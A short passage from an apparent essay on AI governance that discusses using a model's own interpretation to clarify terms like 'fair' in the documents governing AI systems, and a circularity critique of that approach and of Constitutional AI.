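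Kolt and colleagues suggest that the same technique could clarify key terms in the documents that govern AI systems, though they also cite its critics. But if developers ask a model what "fair" means and then train it to be fair in that sense, its existing understanding of the word sets the standard for its own behaviour, a problem that did not arise in the trampoline case. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* makes a similar criticism of Constitutional AI, in which a model interprets its principles using whatever sense of the words it picked up in training.
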